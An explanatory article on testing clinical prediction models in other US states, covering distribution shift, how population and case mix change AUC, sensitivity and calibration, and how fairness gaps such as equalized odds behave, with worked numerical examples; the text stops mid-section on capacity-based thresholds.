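# Testing clinical prediction models across states: how population differences affect accuracy and fairness estimates

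## What it means to test a clinical model on another state

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, and returns the estimated probability of an outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death or a return to the hospital. The prognostic model PREDICT, for example, estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. Some models are regression equations with a handful of terms, and others are neural networks that take X-rays or whole medical records as input. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report that there are more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of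 COVID-19, and that clinicians routinely use very few of them.

Researchers build a model on one set of patients, the development data, and measure its performance on a separate set, the test data, which may come from another state. If the model does worse on the test data, either overall or for one racial group, the cause may lie in the patients, the records or the model, and a single accuracy figure does not show which.

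### From a predicted risk to a decision

Using a predicted risk to decide who needs action requires a threshold, the risk at or above which the model flags a patient. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinic that suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, men whose true risk is 6% can be flagged and have biopsies they did not need. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

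The table below shows 100 invented patients, half from group A and half from group B. For simplicity, the model gives each patient a risk of either 10% or 50%, and the clinic flags anyone at 20% or above.

| Predicted risk | A, outcome | A, no outcome | B, outcome | B, no outcome | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (flagged) | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 10% (not flagged) | 2 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

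The model flags 14 of the 20 patients who have the outcome, so its true positive rate, or sensitivity, is 70% and its false negative rate is 30%. It also flags 12 of the 80 patients without the outcome, a false positive rate of 15%. All three rates depend on the threshold.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic). Among all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, the AUC is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. In this example there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The model ranks 952 correctly and ties on 576, so the AUC is (952 + 288) / 1,600, or about 0.78. Random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

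Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates. Overall, the model predicts 26 × 0.5 + 74 × 0.1 = 20.4 outcomes, close to the 20 that occur. But it gives every flagged patient a 50% risk, while the outcome occurs in 8 of 12 flagged patients in group A (67%) and 6 of 14 in group B (43%). The AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

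A fairness gap is the difference between demographic groups in a chosen measure. Sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The false positive rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, a gap of 10 points. The equalized odds difference is the largest difference between any two groups in either rate, so here it is 20 points. If the model had correctly identified two more patients in group B, there would have been no gap in sensitivity.

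### Random and geographic splits

A model should not be scored on the patients used to build it, because it can fit chance patterns in their data, a problem called overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial, predicting death within 28 days from four clinical variables and ten variables of random noise. When they built models on small samples and scored each on its own sample, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815.

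One common remedy is a random split, which divides the patients in a single dataset into a development group and a test group. Both groups have the same expected share of older people, Black patients, severe cases and everything else, recorded or not. Any differences between them are due to chance and shrink as the dataset grows. A random split can therefore expose overfitting, but it gives little indication of how well the model would work at a hospital elsewhere. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two groups independent, since both come from the same source, and they point out that in a very large dataset the model scores almost the same on both.

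A geographic split trains the model on patients from some states, regions or hospitals and tests it on patients from others. The two populations need not be alike, and more data will not reduce any difference between them, though it will allow a more precise estimate of that difference.

External validation means testing an existing model on patients from a place, period or source that its builders did not use. If the new patients closely resemble the development patients, a good result is evidence of reproducibility, meaning that the model works again on the same sort of people. If they differ, a good result is evidence of transportability, which is a stronger claim. Collins and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Crossing a state line does not determine where a test falls on that continuum. Moving a model from Kansas City, Missouri, to Kansas City, Kansas, may test little more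 than reproducibility, while moving it from Boston to the Mississippi Delta tests transportability.

Hospitals tested in different states often differ in other ways too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested the model at one large academic hospital in Michigan, another in Oregon, six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and a safety-net hospital in Ohio, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. A difference between the Ohio and Michigan results could be due to the state or the type of hospital. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation a snapshot and favor testing at many locations. Internal-external cross-validation, which holds out each state in turn for testing, gives a range of results instead of one.

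### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the development data and the test data in the joint distribution of predictors and outcomes, that is, in how often each combination of patient characteristics and outcome occurs. Write X for the characteristics and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

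P(X) is how common each kind of patient is. P(Y | X) is the risk of the outcome for a given kind of patient, which a prediction model estimates. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X | Y) is how common each kind of patient is among those with and without the outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in patient characteristics, P(X), while the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries. Across the nine largest centers, mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years and the median size of the largest lesion from 49 to 70 millimeters. Cancer centers within Italy also differed from one another. A model that estimates risk correctly for every kind of patient would stay calibrated under such a shift, but its AUC could still change because some sets of patients are harder to rank than others. A model that estimates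 risk incorrectly for a rare kind of patient does worse where such patients are common.

Prevalence shift, usually called label shift in machine learning, is a change in outcome frequency, P(Y), while the characteristics of patients with the outcome, and of those without it, stay the same. In the same ovarian study, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, against 10% at other centers. To extend the example of 100 patients above, suppose that 40 of 100 patients in another state have the outcome, and that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay at 70% and 15%. The model now flags 28 patients with the outcome and 9 without, so 76% of flagged patients have it, up from 54%. The model still assigns each of them a 50% risk, so it is now poorly calibrated, although its AUC has not changed. In practice, prevalence rarely changes alone. Cancer centers, for example,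 probably see different kinds of tumors as well as more malignant ones.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same recorded characteristics carry a different risk. This happened in Great Britain and Ireland with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, as patients became older on average and more of them had had a recent heart attack, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred, most likely because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Its AUC showed no steady decline over the decade, so monitoring AUC alone would have missed the problem. This shift happened over time, but a difference in surgical care between two states would affect a model in the same way.

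### What changes at a state line

All three shifts can occur at once when a model is tested in another state. The most visible difference between states is in who lives there. The table compares the U.S. Census Bureau's current figures for Washington, Virginia and Mississippi. The national column is calculated from the July 2024 counts in the Maryland Department of Planning's *Race And Hispanic Origin Population Estimates for the United States and States*.

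| Share of residents | Washington | Virginia | Mississippi | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 72.4% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| Black alone | 4.7% | 20.0% | 36.8% | 13.7% |
| Asian alone | 11.8% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

The columns may not all come from the same year's estimates, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the large differences are real. A random sample of 1,000 residents would include about 47 Black people in Washington and 368 in Mississippi. The Census Bureau counts Hispanic origin separately from race, and Hispanic residents make up 11.6% of Virginia's population and 4.6% of Mississippi's. The three states differ little in age, with 17.6% to 19.3% of residents aged 65 or over.

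These figures describe residents, but clinical models are used on patients. Population mix means the share of a dataset that each demographic group makes up, which can differ greatly from the group's share of the state population. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, a June 2026 study from the care-management company Waymark, compares members of its programs in Washington and Virginia. Asian members make up 59.7% of the Washington group, about five times their share of the state, because of the area that the insurer there serves. Black members make up 12.4% in Washington and 43.9% in Virginia. Researchers have to measure the mix in the dataset they are using, and medical records often code race unreliably.

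Case-mix is the wider term, covering the whole distribution of patient characteristics and illness severity, including differences within a demographic group. For example, two datasets can have the same share of Black patients even though the Black patients in one are, on average, ten years older and much sicker. Analysts can adjust for differences in case-mix by standardization, which recomputes a performance figure as if the test population had a chosen reference mix of patients. They can only standardize on characteristics that were recorded.

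Insurance affects who appears in the data. Each state has its own rules on who qualifies for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and what it covers, so Medicaid members differ from state to state. In Mississippi, 12.6% of people under 65 have no health insurance, compared with 8.3% in Virginia. People without insurance tend to see doctors less, which leaves their illnesses out of the records a model learns from.

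Care also varies, both within and between states. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) reports that rural areas are short of both general and specialist physicians, and that at least half the counties in 36 states are rural. It also cites widely used sepsis and readmission models whose performance differed between facilities of a single health system.

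Differences in record-keeping are harder to see. Van Calster and colleagues report that when 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals asked women with ovarian tumors about hormonal therapy, the share recorded as using it ranged from roughly zero to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. In a model, this variation would look like a difference between patients. In the Waymark data, 17.9% of the Virginia members and 2.5% of the Washington members have a recorded mental health disorder. A sevenfold difference in actual illness is hard to believe, so coding habits or eligibility rules probably explain part of the gap. The outcome rate also differs by 16 percentage points between the two groups, so moving from one state to the other changes the members' characteristics, the outcome frequency and quite possibly the relation between them, all at once.

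### Where US training data come from

All this matters more because developers of deep learning models, which are many-layered neural networks, mostly did not draw their patients from the whole country. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, searched the medical literature from 2015 to 2019 for diagnostic algorithms trained on US patients. According to *AI training sets often aren't geographically diverse*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, they counted only studies that compared the algorithm with physicians or had the two work together, in one of six specialties such as radiology, dermatology and cardiology.

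Seventy-four studies qualified, and 56 of them used at least one group of patients that the researchers could trace to a state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14, Pennsylvania in 5 and Maryland in 4. Some studies used patients from more than one state, so the counts overlap. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the traceable studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients only from those three states. Thirty-four states supplied no traceable group, including Washington, Virginia and Mississippi.

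The count covers studies rather than patients, and it leaves out the many models that work from ordinary medical records. The researchers also found 23 multistate groups, largely from federal research consortia and industry trials or databases, which may well have included people from the 34 missing states. The work established that most of these algorithms were trained on data from a narrow set of places, which is a reason to test them in others, but as Stanford HAI acknowledges, it did not find that any algorithm had failed patients elsewhere.

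No one seems to have repeated the state-by-state count since, but there are partial updates. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 public summaries of AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. The share mentioning a test at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%, though a device's test sites can all be in one state. Some training sets also cover more of the country now. The one behind *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) holds notes from 192 practices in 44 states, and about 36% of its patients live in rural ZIP codes.

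Other evidence is less encouraging. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, a March 2026 review of 171 studies worldwide, found that the US samples came mostly from affluent regions or cities. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review, found that 44% of US studies gave no ethnic breakdown of their training data, so readers can't compare the population mix with that of another place. Brown and Davis searched for research since 2010 on AI in rural American health care and found 26 papers. Fourteen concerned predictive models, and only one of those reported external validation in a different place.

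## How population mix changes an accuracy figure

An overall accuracy figure is an average over everyone in the test data, so it depends on who those people are as well as on the model. When researchers test a model in a state with a different population mix, the figure can rise or fall even if the model is just as accurate for each group as it was before.

### The group figures and their weights

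For most measures, the overall figure is a weighted average of the group figures:

overall figure = (weight of A × figure for A) + (weight of B × figure for B) + ...

The weights add up to 1, and how they are calculated depends on the measure. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, so each group's weight is its share of all patients. Sensitivity covers only patients who have the outcome, so each group's weight is its share of those patients. The false positive rate covers only patients without the outcome, so each group's weight is its share of that population.

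Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B. In one state, group A makes up 90% of the patients with the outcome, so overall sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.78. In a second state, group A makes up 55% of them, so overall sensitivity is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.71. The seven-point drop comes entirely from the difference in population mix, though it could be mistaken for a failure of the model to transfer.

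The drop equals the change in A's weight multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.35 × 0.20. In the Waymark data, the share of Black members is 31.5 percentage points higher in Virginia than in Washington. If a model's sensitivity were 20 points lower for Black members than for everyone else, and the outcome were equally common in all groups, the same calculation would put overall sensitivity about 6 points lower in Virginia. If the model worked equally well for everyone, the mix would make no difference. The overall figure must also lie between the best and worst group figures. No mix of 0.80 and 0.60 can produce 0.55, so an overall sensitivity of 0.55 in the second state would mean that the model had become worse for at least one group.

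Overall sensitivity weights each group by its share of the patients who have the outcome. A table of the population mix does not give these weights, because the outcome may be more common in one group than in another. In a sample of 1,000 patients, 700 from group A and 300 from group B, if 10% of each group have the outcome, A accounts for 70% of the outcomes and overall sensitivity is 0.74. If the rate is instead 10% in A and 30% in B, A accounts for only 70 of the 160 outcomes, and overall sensitivity is 0.69.

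A change in mix can also hide a real decline. Suppose researchers move the model the other way, from the second state to the first, and sensitivity falls by two points in each group, to 0.78 in A and 0.58 in B. Overall sensitivity still rises, from 0.71 to 0.76, because 90% of the outcomes now occur in A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Standardization, which applies the same weights to both states, would show the two-point fall.

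The group figures are averages too. If a model catches 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, and two-thirds of the cases in group A are severe, its sensitivity in group A is 80%. In a state where only a third of the group's cases are severe, its sensitivity is 70%. Splitting the results by race therefore removes the effect of racial mix but leaves the effect of any other difference in case-mix.

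### Why the AUC behaves differently

The AUC averages over pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. In many of these pairs, the two patients come from different groups, so the pair counts toward the overall AUC but not toward either group's own AUC. The overall AUC is therefore not a weighted average of the AUCs within each group.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula. With two groups it has four terms:

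AUC = p(A) × q(A) × AUC(A, A) + p(B) × q(B) × AUC(B, B) + p(A) × q(B) × AUC(A, B) + p(B) × q(A) × AUC(B, A)

p(A) is the proportion of patients with the outcome who are in group A, and q(A) is the proportion of patients without the outcome who are in group A. AUC(A, B) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome from A gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it from B. AUC(A, A) and AUC(B, B) are the ordinary within-group AUCs.

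For example, suppose that in every state, 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease. State 1's test data cover 100 older and 100 younger patients, and State 2's cover 180 older and 20 younger. The model ranks each type of pair as well in State 1 as in State 2.

| Patient with the disease | Patient without it | Ranked correctly | Share of pairs, State 1 | Share of pairs, State 2 |
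|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Older | 0.75 | 32.0% | 83.4% |
| Younger | Younger | 0.75 | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| Older | Younger | 0.90 | 48.0% | 13.9% |
| Younger | Older | 0.50 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| **Overall AUC** | | | **0.80** | **0.77** |

The AUC falls from 0.80 in State 1 to 0.77 in State 2, although nothing within either age group has changed. In State 1, almost half of the pairs match an older patient who has the disease with a younger patient who does not. These pairs are easy to rank because the model gives most older people higher risks, and they are far less common in State 2. In both states, the overall AUC is also higher than the AUC of 0.75 within each age group, whereas overall sensitivity can never be higher than the sensitivity in every group.

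The overall AUC can also be lower than every within-group AUC, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out. This happens when the model ranks patients well within each group but badly between groups. For instance, if one hospital records more diagnoses per patient than another, a model might overestimate risk for all of that hospital's patients. Healthy patients there would then get higher risk scores than sick patients at the other hospital.

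Kallus and Zhou used data from the Framingham heart study to train a model that predicts ten-year risk of coronary heart disease. Its AUC was 0.768 for both men and women when each sex was assessed separately. But the model ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, and women who developed it above men who did not in only 73.7%. Its overall AUC would therefore change in a population with a different balance of male and female cases, even if the AUC within each sex stayed at 0.768.

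The same problem arises when researchers test a model in several states and pool all the patients into one AUC. Suppose the outcome rate is 40% in one state and 10% in another, with 100 patients from each. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their state would have an AUC of 0.50 within each state but 0.70 in the pooled data, because it would rank every patient in the first state above every patient in the second. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) avoids this by calculating an AUC for each cohort separately and then averaging the results with a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between cohorts.

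### Narrow and wide ranges of patients

In the table above, differences in age account for much of the model's ability to rank people. It would lose that advantage in a state where everyone was about the same age. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs*, a September 2026 analysis of Chile's national health survey, a model for detecting high blood pressure had an AUC of 0.89 overall, but between 0.74 and 0.76 within each of three age bands. A clinic that saw only people over 65 should expect an AUC of about 0.75 from this model, which would not mean the model had failed there.

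AUC therefore depends on how widely the patients' risks vary as well as on whether the predictions are right. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, separated these two influences in a simulation with a single predictor. When they reduced the predictor's spread by a quarter without changing its effect on the outcome, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, though the model was as correct as before. When they instead widened the spread by half and weakened the predictor's true effect by a third, the model overstated that effect, but its AUC stayed at 0.92. If its predictions had been right for those patients, the AUC would have been 0.96.

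Real data show both effects. Nieboer and colleagues built a model on one trial to predict death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in that trial and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these, the AUC fell to 0.68 mainly because the patients were more alike. In eight of the 14, the model's coefficients were substantially wrong. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, a review of models for ten-year cardiovascular risk, found that the AUC tended to be higher where patients' ages and total cholesterol varied more, but lower where HDL cholesterol varied more.

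### Van Amsterdam's causal account

Discrimination and calibration can both change with the patients. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that which of them to expect to hold depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

Prognosis usually goes from causes to effects. Age and cholesterol contribute to a future heart attack, and the model uses them to predict it. Diagnosis usually goes the other way, since a heart attack that is already happening causes the chest pain and the abnormal heart tracing from which the model infers it. Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. With X for the patient's characteristics and Y for the outcome, as before, the result is:

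| | What shifts | What stays the same | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis (X causes Y) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Holds | Changes |
| Diagnosis (Y causes X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Changes | Holds |

These are the covariate shift and prevalence shift described in the previous section. The causal argument also gives a reason to expect one or the other for a particular model.

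For prognosis, the proof starts with a model that gives every kind of patient exactly the right risk in the development data. Because P(Y | X) stays the same, each kind of patient has the same risk in the new state, so the model's predictions are still right. The calibration error for the whole population is the average of the errors for each kind of patient, weighted by how common that kind is. Each error is zero, so the average is zero whatever the mix of patients. The proof also requires that every kind of patient in the new state was present in the development data, since the model could be wrong about kinds that were not.

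The AUC, however, usually changes with the population mix. It depends on P(X | Y), the mix of characteristics among patients with the outcome and among those without it, and changing P(X) generally changes both. The AUC falls if the new patients' risks are closer together and rises if they are further apart. Van Amsterdam notes that two such changes could cancel out, leaving the AUC unchanged by coincidence.

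The starting condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires predictions to be right on average among patients with the same predicted risk. In the previous section's example of 100 patients, the 50% prediction was close to the 54% rate among flagged patients, but too low for group A and too high for group B. In a state where almost everyone belonged to group A, the model would underestimate risk among flagged patients, even if each kind of patient had the same true risk as before. A change in population mix alone can therefore make a prognostic model lose calibration if its predictions were already wrong for some groups.

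In diagnosis, sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the disease. If P(X | Y) is the same in the new state, these patients have the same mix of symptoms and test results, and so the same distribution of predicted risks. The share above the threshold therefore stays the same, however many of them there are. The false positive rate stays the same for the same reason, since it depends only on patients without the disease. The AUC doesn't change either, because it compares a random patient with the disease to a random patient without it.

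Calibration fails because the same symptoms indicate a higher risk where the disease is more common. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. If 20% of patients have the disease, the odds are 1 to 4 before seeing the symptoms and 4 to 4 afterward, a risk of 50%. The same symptoms indicate a risk of 67% where a third of patients have the disease, and 80% where half do. A model trained on the first population would still predict 50% in the other two.

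Some models fit neither pattern. Yellow fingers can help predict lung cancer, but neither causes the other, because smoking causes both. If the share of smokers changes, both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can change, so neither measure is guaranteed to stay the same.

Van Amsterdam advises expecting a prognostic model's AUC to change in a new population, but investigating any marked change in its calibration. A diagnostic model will probably need recalibration in any new population. He also argues that a change in only one of the two measures is better evidence of a robust model than no change in either, because when neither changes, the populations were probably too similar to test robustness.

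### How well the theory fits real models

Van Amsterdam checked the theory against a public registry of cardiovascular models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the change in the model's advantage over random ranking as a percentage of its original advantage. A model whose AUC goes from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, has lost 0.06 of its 0.30 advantage, or 20%. This change varied more among prognostic models than among diagnostic ones, as it should if the theory is right. The variance was about 8.2 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1), so the typical change was nearly three times as large.

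The result supports the theory only weakly, because just 16 of the 1,170 validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The registry also had no numerical data on calibration, so the check could not test the other half of the theory, that calibration is more stable for prognosis. The labels "prognostic" and "diagnostic" are also only rough guides to causal direction. Many diagnostic models include age, for example, which may contribute to a disease but is never caused by it.

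Other factors could also explain the difference. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), which compiled the data, found that the median validation included only 68 patients with the outcome, few enough for chance to move the AUC noticeably. It also found that models lost a median of 17% of their advantage when the new patients were only distantly related to the development patients, and 4% when closely related. If researchers happened to test the diagnostic models on more similar patients, that alone would have made their AUCs more stable. Finally, van Amsterdam's significance test assumes that the results are independent, but many concern the same model. For example, the full registry includes 94 validations of the heart surgery model EuroSCORE, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90.

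Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the theory's account of diagnosis also has difficulty with diseases that vary in severity, because it treats every disease as either present or absent. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a condition like diabetes, which doctors diagnose when a measurement such as blood sugar passes a cutoff. Their simulated test had some random error, so most of the people it misclassified were close to the cutoff. When the average level in the population was higher, the condition was more common and a smaller share of the people who had it were borderline cases, so sensitivity rose. The false positive rate also rose, because a larger share of the people without the condition were close to the cutoff.

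The effect can be large enough to matter to a doctor. Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example of a test for bacterial infection. When researchers compare clear cases from a hospital clinic with patients who came in for something else, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. (Specificity is one minus the false positive rate.) In a study of the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the hospital figures, but only 50% based on the general population figures. Correcting for prevalence is not enough, because the patients with the disease also differ between the two studies.

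There is evidence that calibration often does not hold in practice for prognostic models. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, tested 104 models on clinical trial data, in 158 model-trial pairings. The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. They attribute about half of the loss to the narrower range of patients in the trials, as the theory would suggest, and half to errors in the models. In acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, the difference in patients explained almost all of the loss. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and a model whose predicted risks were exactly right would have scored 0.71.

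But calibration was also poor. The median calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was 0.64, so high predicted risks were typically too high and low ones too low. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about half the outcome rate, so where 10% of patients had the outcome, predictions were typically off by about 5 percentage points.

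This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the model was right about every kind of patient at the start and that only the recorded causes have shifted. Overfitted models fail the first condition and typically produce slopes below 1. The second fails whenever the populations also differ in something that affects the outcome but isn't in the model, such as treatment. Many of the trials were from an earlier era of heart treatment. Two states can also differ in treatment at the same time, for example if Medicaid pays for a drug in only one of them. That would be a concept shift, and a prognostic model could lose its calibration even if both states had the same population mix.

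## How population mix changes a fairness figure

A fairness gap is a difference between two groups, not an average over the whole population like overall accuracy. The gap between Black and white patients can therefore stay the same when a model is moved to a state with more Black patients and fewer white ones. If the gap changes by more than chance, the two states must differ in something besides their population mix, or the researchers must have changed the model or the threshold.

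### When the gap stays the same

Suppose a model f flags every patient whose predicted risk is at least t, and two states differ only in how many patients belong to each group. Within a group, the patients in one state are just like the patients in the other. The expected gap in the true positive rate is then the same in both states, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The true positive rate in group A is P(f(X) ≥ t | Y = 1, group A), which depends only on f, on t and on the characteristics of group A's patients who have the outcome.
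2. None of these differs between the states, so A's rate is the same in both. So is B's rate, and therefore the difference between them.

Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives the same result for the false positive rate. Neither line includes a group's share of the population. The result applies only to the expected gap, because the observed gap also includes sampling error, which can be large in a small group.

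Even if each group's sensitivity is the same in every state, the gap between one group and the whole population depends on the population mix, unlike the gap between two groups. In the previous section's first example, sensitivity was 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and overall sensitivity was 0.78 in one state and 0.71 in the other. Group B's sensitivity was therefore 18 points below the overall figure in the first state and 11 points below it in the second, although it was 20 points below group A's in both. The gap between Black patients and "everyone else" also depends on the mix if the model's sensitivity varies among the other groups.

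*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines a model as fair if its results stay stable when the group mix changes. Under this definition, the fairness gap is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast one quantity can change with another. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which overall sensitivity changed by the gap multiplied by the change in A's weight.

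The outcome rate within each group can also change without affecting the gap in either error rate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, on the condition that P(X | Y, group) stays the same. Within each group, the sick patients must have the same mix of characteristics in both states, and so must the healthy patients. The two-line proof still works because each error rate covers only patients with the outcome or only patients without it. The AUC within each group also stays the same.

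Gaps in other measures can change, however. In this example, the outcome becomes twice as common in group B and stays as common as before in group A:

| | A, both states | B, State 1 | B, State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of patients flagged | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Outcome rate among flagged patients | 54% | 54% | 76% |

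The equalized odds difference is zero in both states. But in State 2 the model flags patients in group B more often than those in group A, and flagged patients in B have a higher risk than flagged patients in A. Asiaee and Aryan show that an informative model cannot flag two groups equally often in both states unless the changes in outcome rate happen to balance.

If both of a model's error rates for a group stay the same in a new state, researchers can estimate the group's outcome rate there before they know anyone's outcome. For example, suppose the model flags 70% of people in group B who have the outcome and 15% of those who don't. If it flags 37% of group B in the new state, the estimated outcome rate is (37 − 15) / (70 − 15), or 40%. This estimate can be wrong if either error rate differs in the new state.

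This is the condition that van Amsterdam expects to hold in diagnosis, applied to each group separately, but it often fails in practice. In a large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that tests tended to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity where the disease was more common. One likely reason is the change in borderline cases that Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated. If a disease is more common among group B's patients in the second state, B's sensitivity and false-positive rate may both rise there, which would change the gaps with group A.

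### When risk differs within a group

In prognosis, the condition usually fails even in theory, because the change is in the patients' characteristics. This example uses a perfectly calibrated model and a threshold of 0.20. In State 1, half of each group has a risk of 0.10 and half has a risk of 0.30. In State 2, group A has the same mix of risks, but 80% of group B has a risk of 0.10 and 20% has a risk of 0.30. The table covers 1,000 group B patients in each state.

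| Group B | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Patients at 30% risk (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Outcomes among patients not flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Outcomes among flagged patients | 150 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 150 / 200 = 75% | 60 / 140 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 350 / 800 = 44% | 140 / 860 = 16% |
| Outcome rate among flagged patients | 30% | 30% |

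Group A has the State 1 figures in both states, so the equalized odds difference goes from zero to 32 points. Yet every prediction is still correct. Group B is healthier in State 2, and more of its remaining outcomes occur in people whose risk really is low. (The outcome rate among flagged patients stays at exactly 30% because there is only one level of risk above the threshold. With several levels it would usually change, though the model would still be calibrated.)

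Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Using the same threshold for everyone is fair to people at the margin, but error rates also count people far from it. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) therefore argue that differences in error rates reflect how risk varies within each group more than the quality of the decisions. In their main example, from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. A model that estimated this risk had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants, although its AUC was 0.76 for them and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by averaging the risks of low-risk and high-risk people. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants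 had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

Closing the sensitivity gap in the medical example would also have drawbacks. To raise group B's sensitivity in State 2 from 43% to 75%, the clinic would have to flag 450 more patients at 10% risk, 405 of whom would never have the outcome. Patients in group A with the same risk would not be flagged. Group B's false positive rate would rise to 63%, replacing the gap in sensitivity with a gap of about 20 points in the false positive rate.

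Insurance rules alone can produce such a change. Suppose State 1 expands Medicaid, and 1,000 more people from group B, all at 10% risk, enter the data. B's sensitivity falls from 75% to 50% and its false positive rate from 44% to 21%, although nothing has changed for the existing patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar hypothetical example, in which prosecutors start charging people with minor drug crimes and a disproportionate number of those charged are Black. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because more low-risk people would come before the courts.

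### When the test population sets the threshold

The two-line proof assumes that the threshold stays fixed. Many clinics instead flag a fixed share of patients, often because a program has a limited number of places. The threshold then depends on everyone in the test population, so a change in group shares alone can alter the gap.

Suppose a care program has room for a quarter of patients. In both states, 30% of group A has a risk of 50%, 15% has a risk of 30%, and 55% has a risk of 10%. In group B the shares are 5%, 15% and 80%. Group A makes up 80% of patients in State 1 and 20% in State 2.

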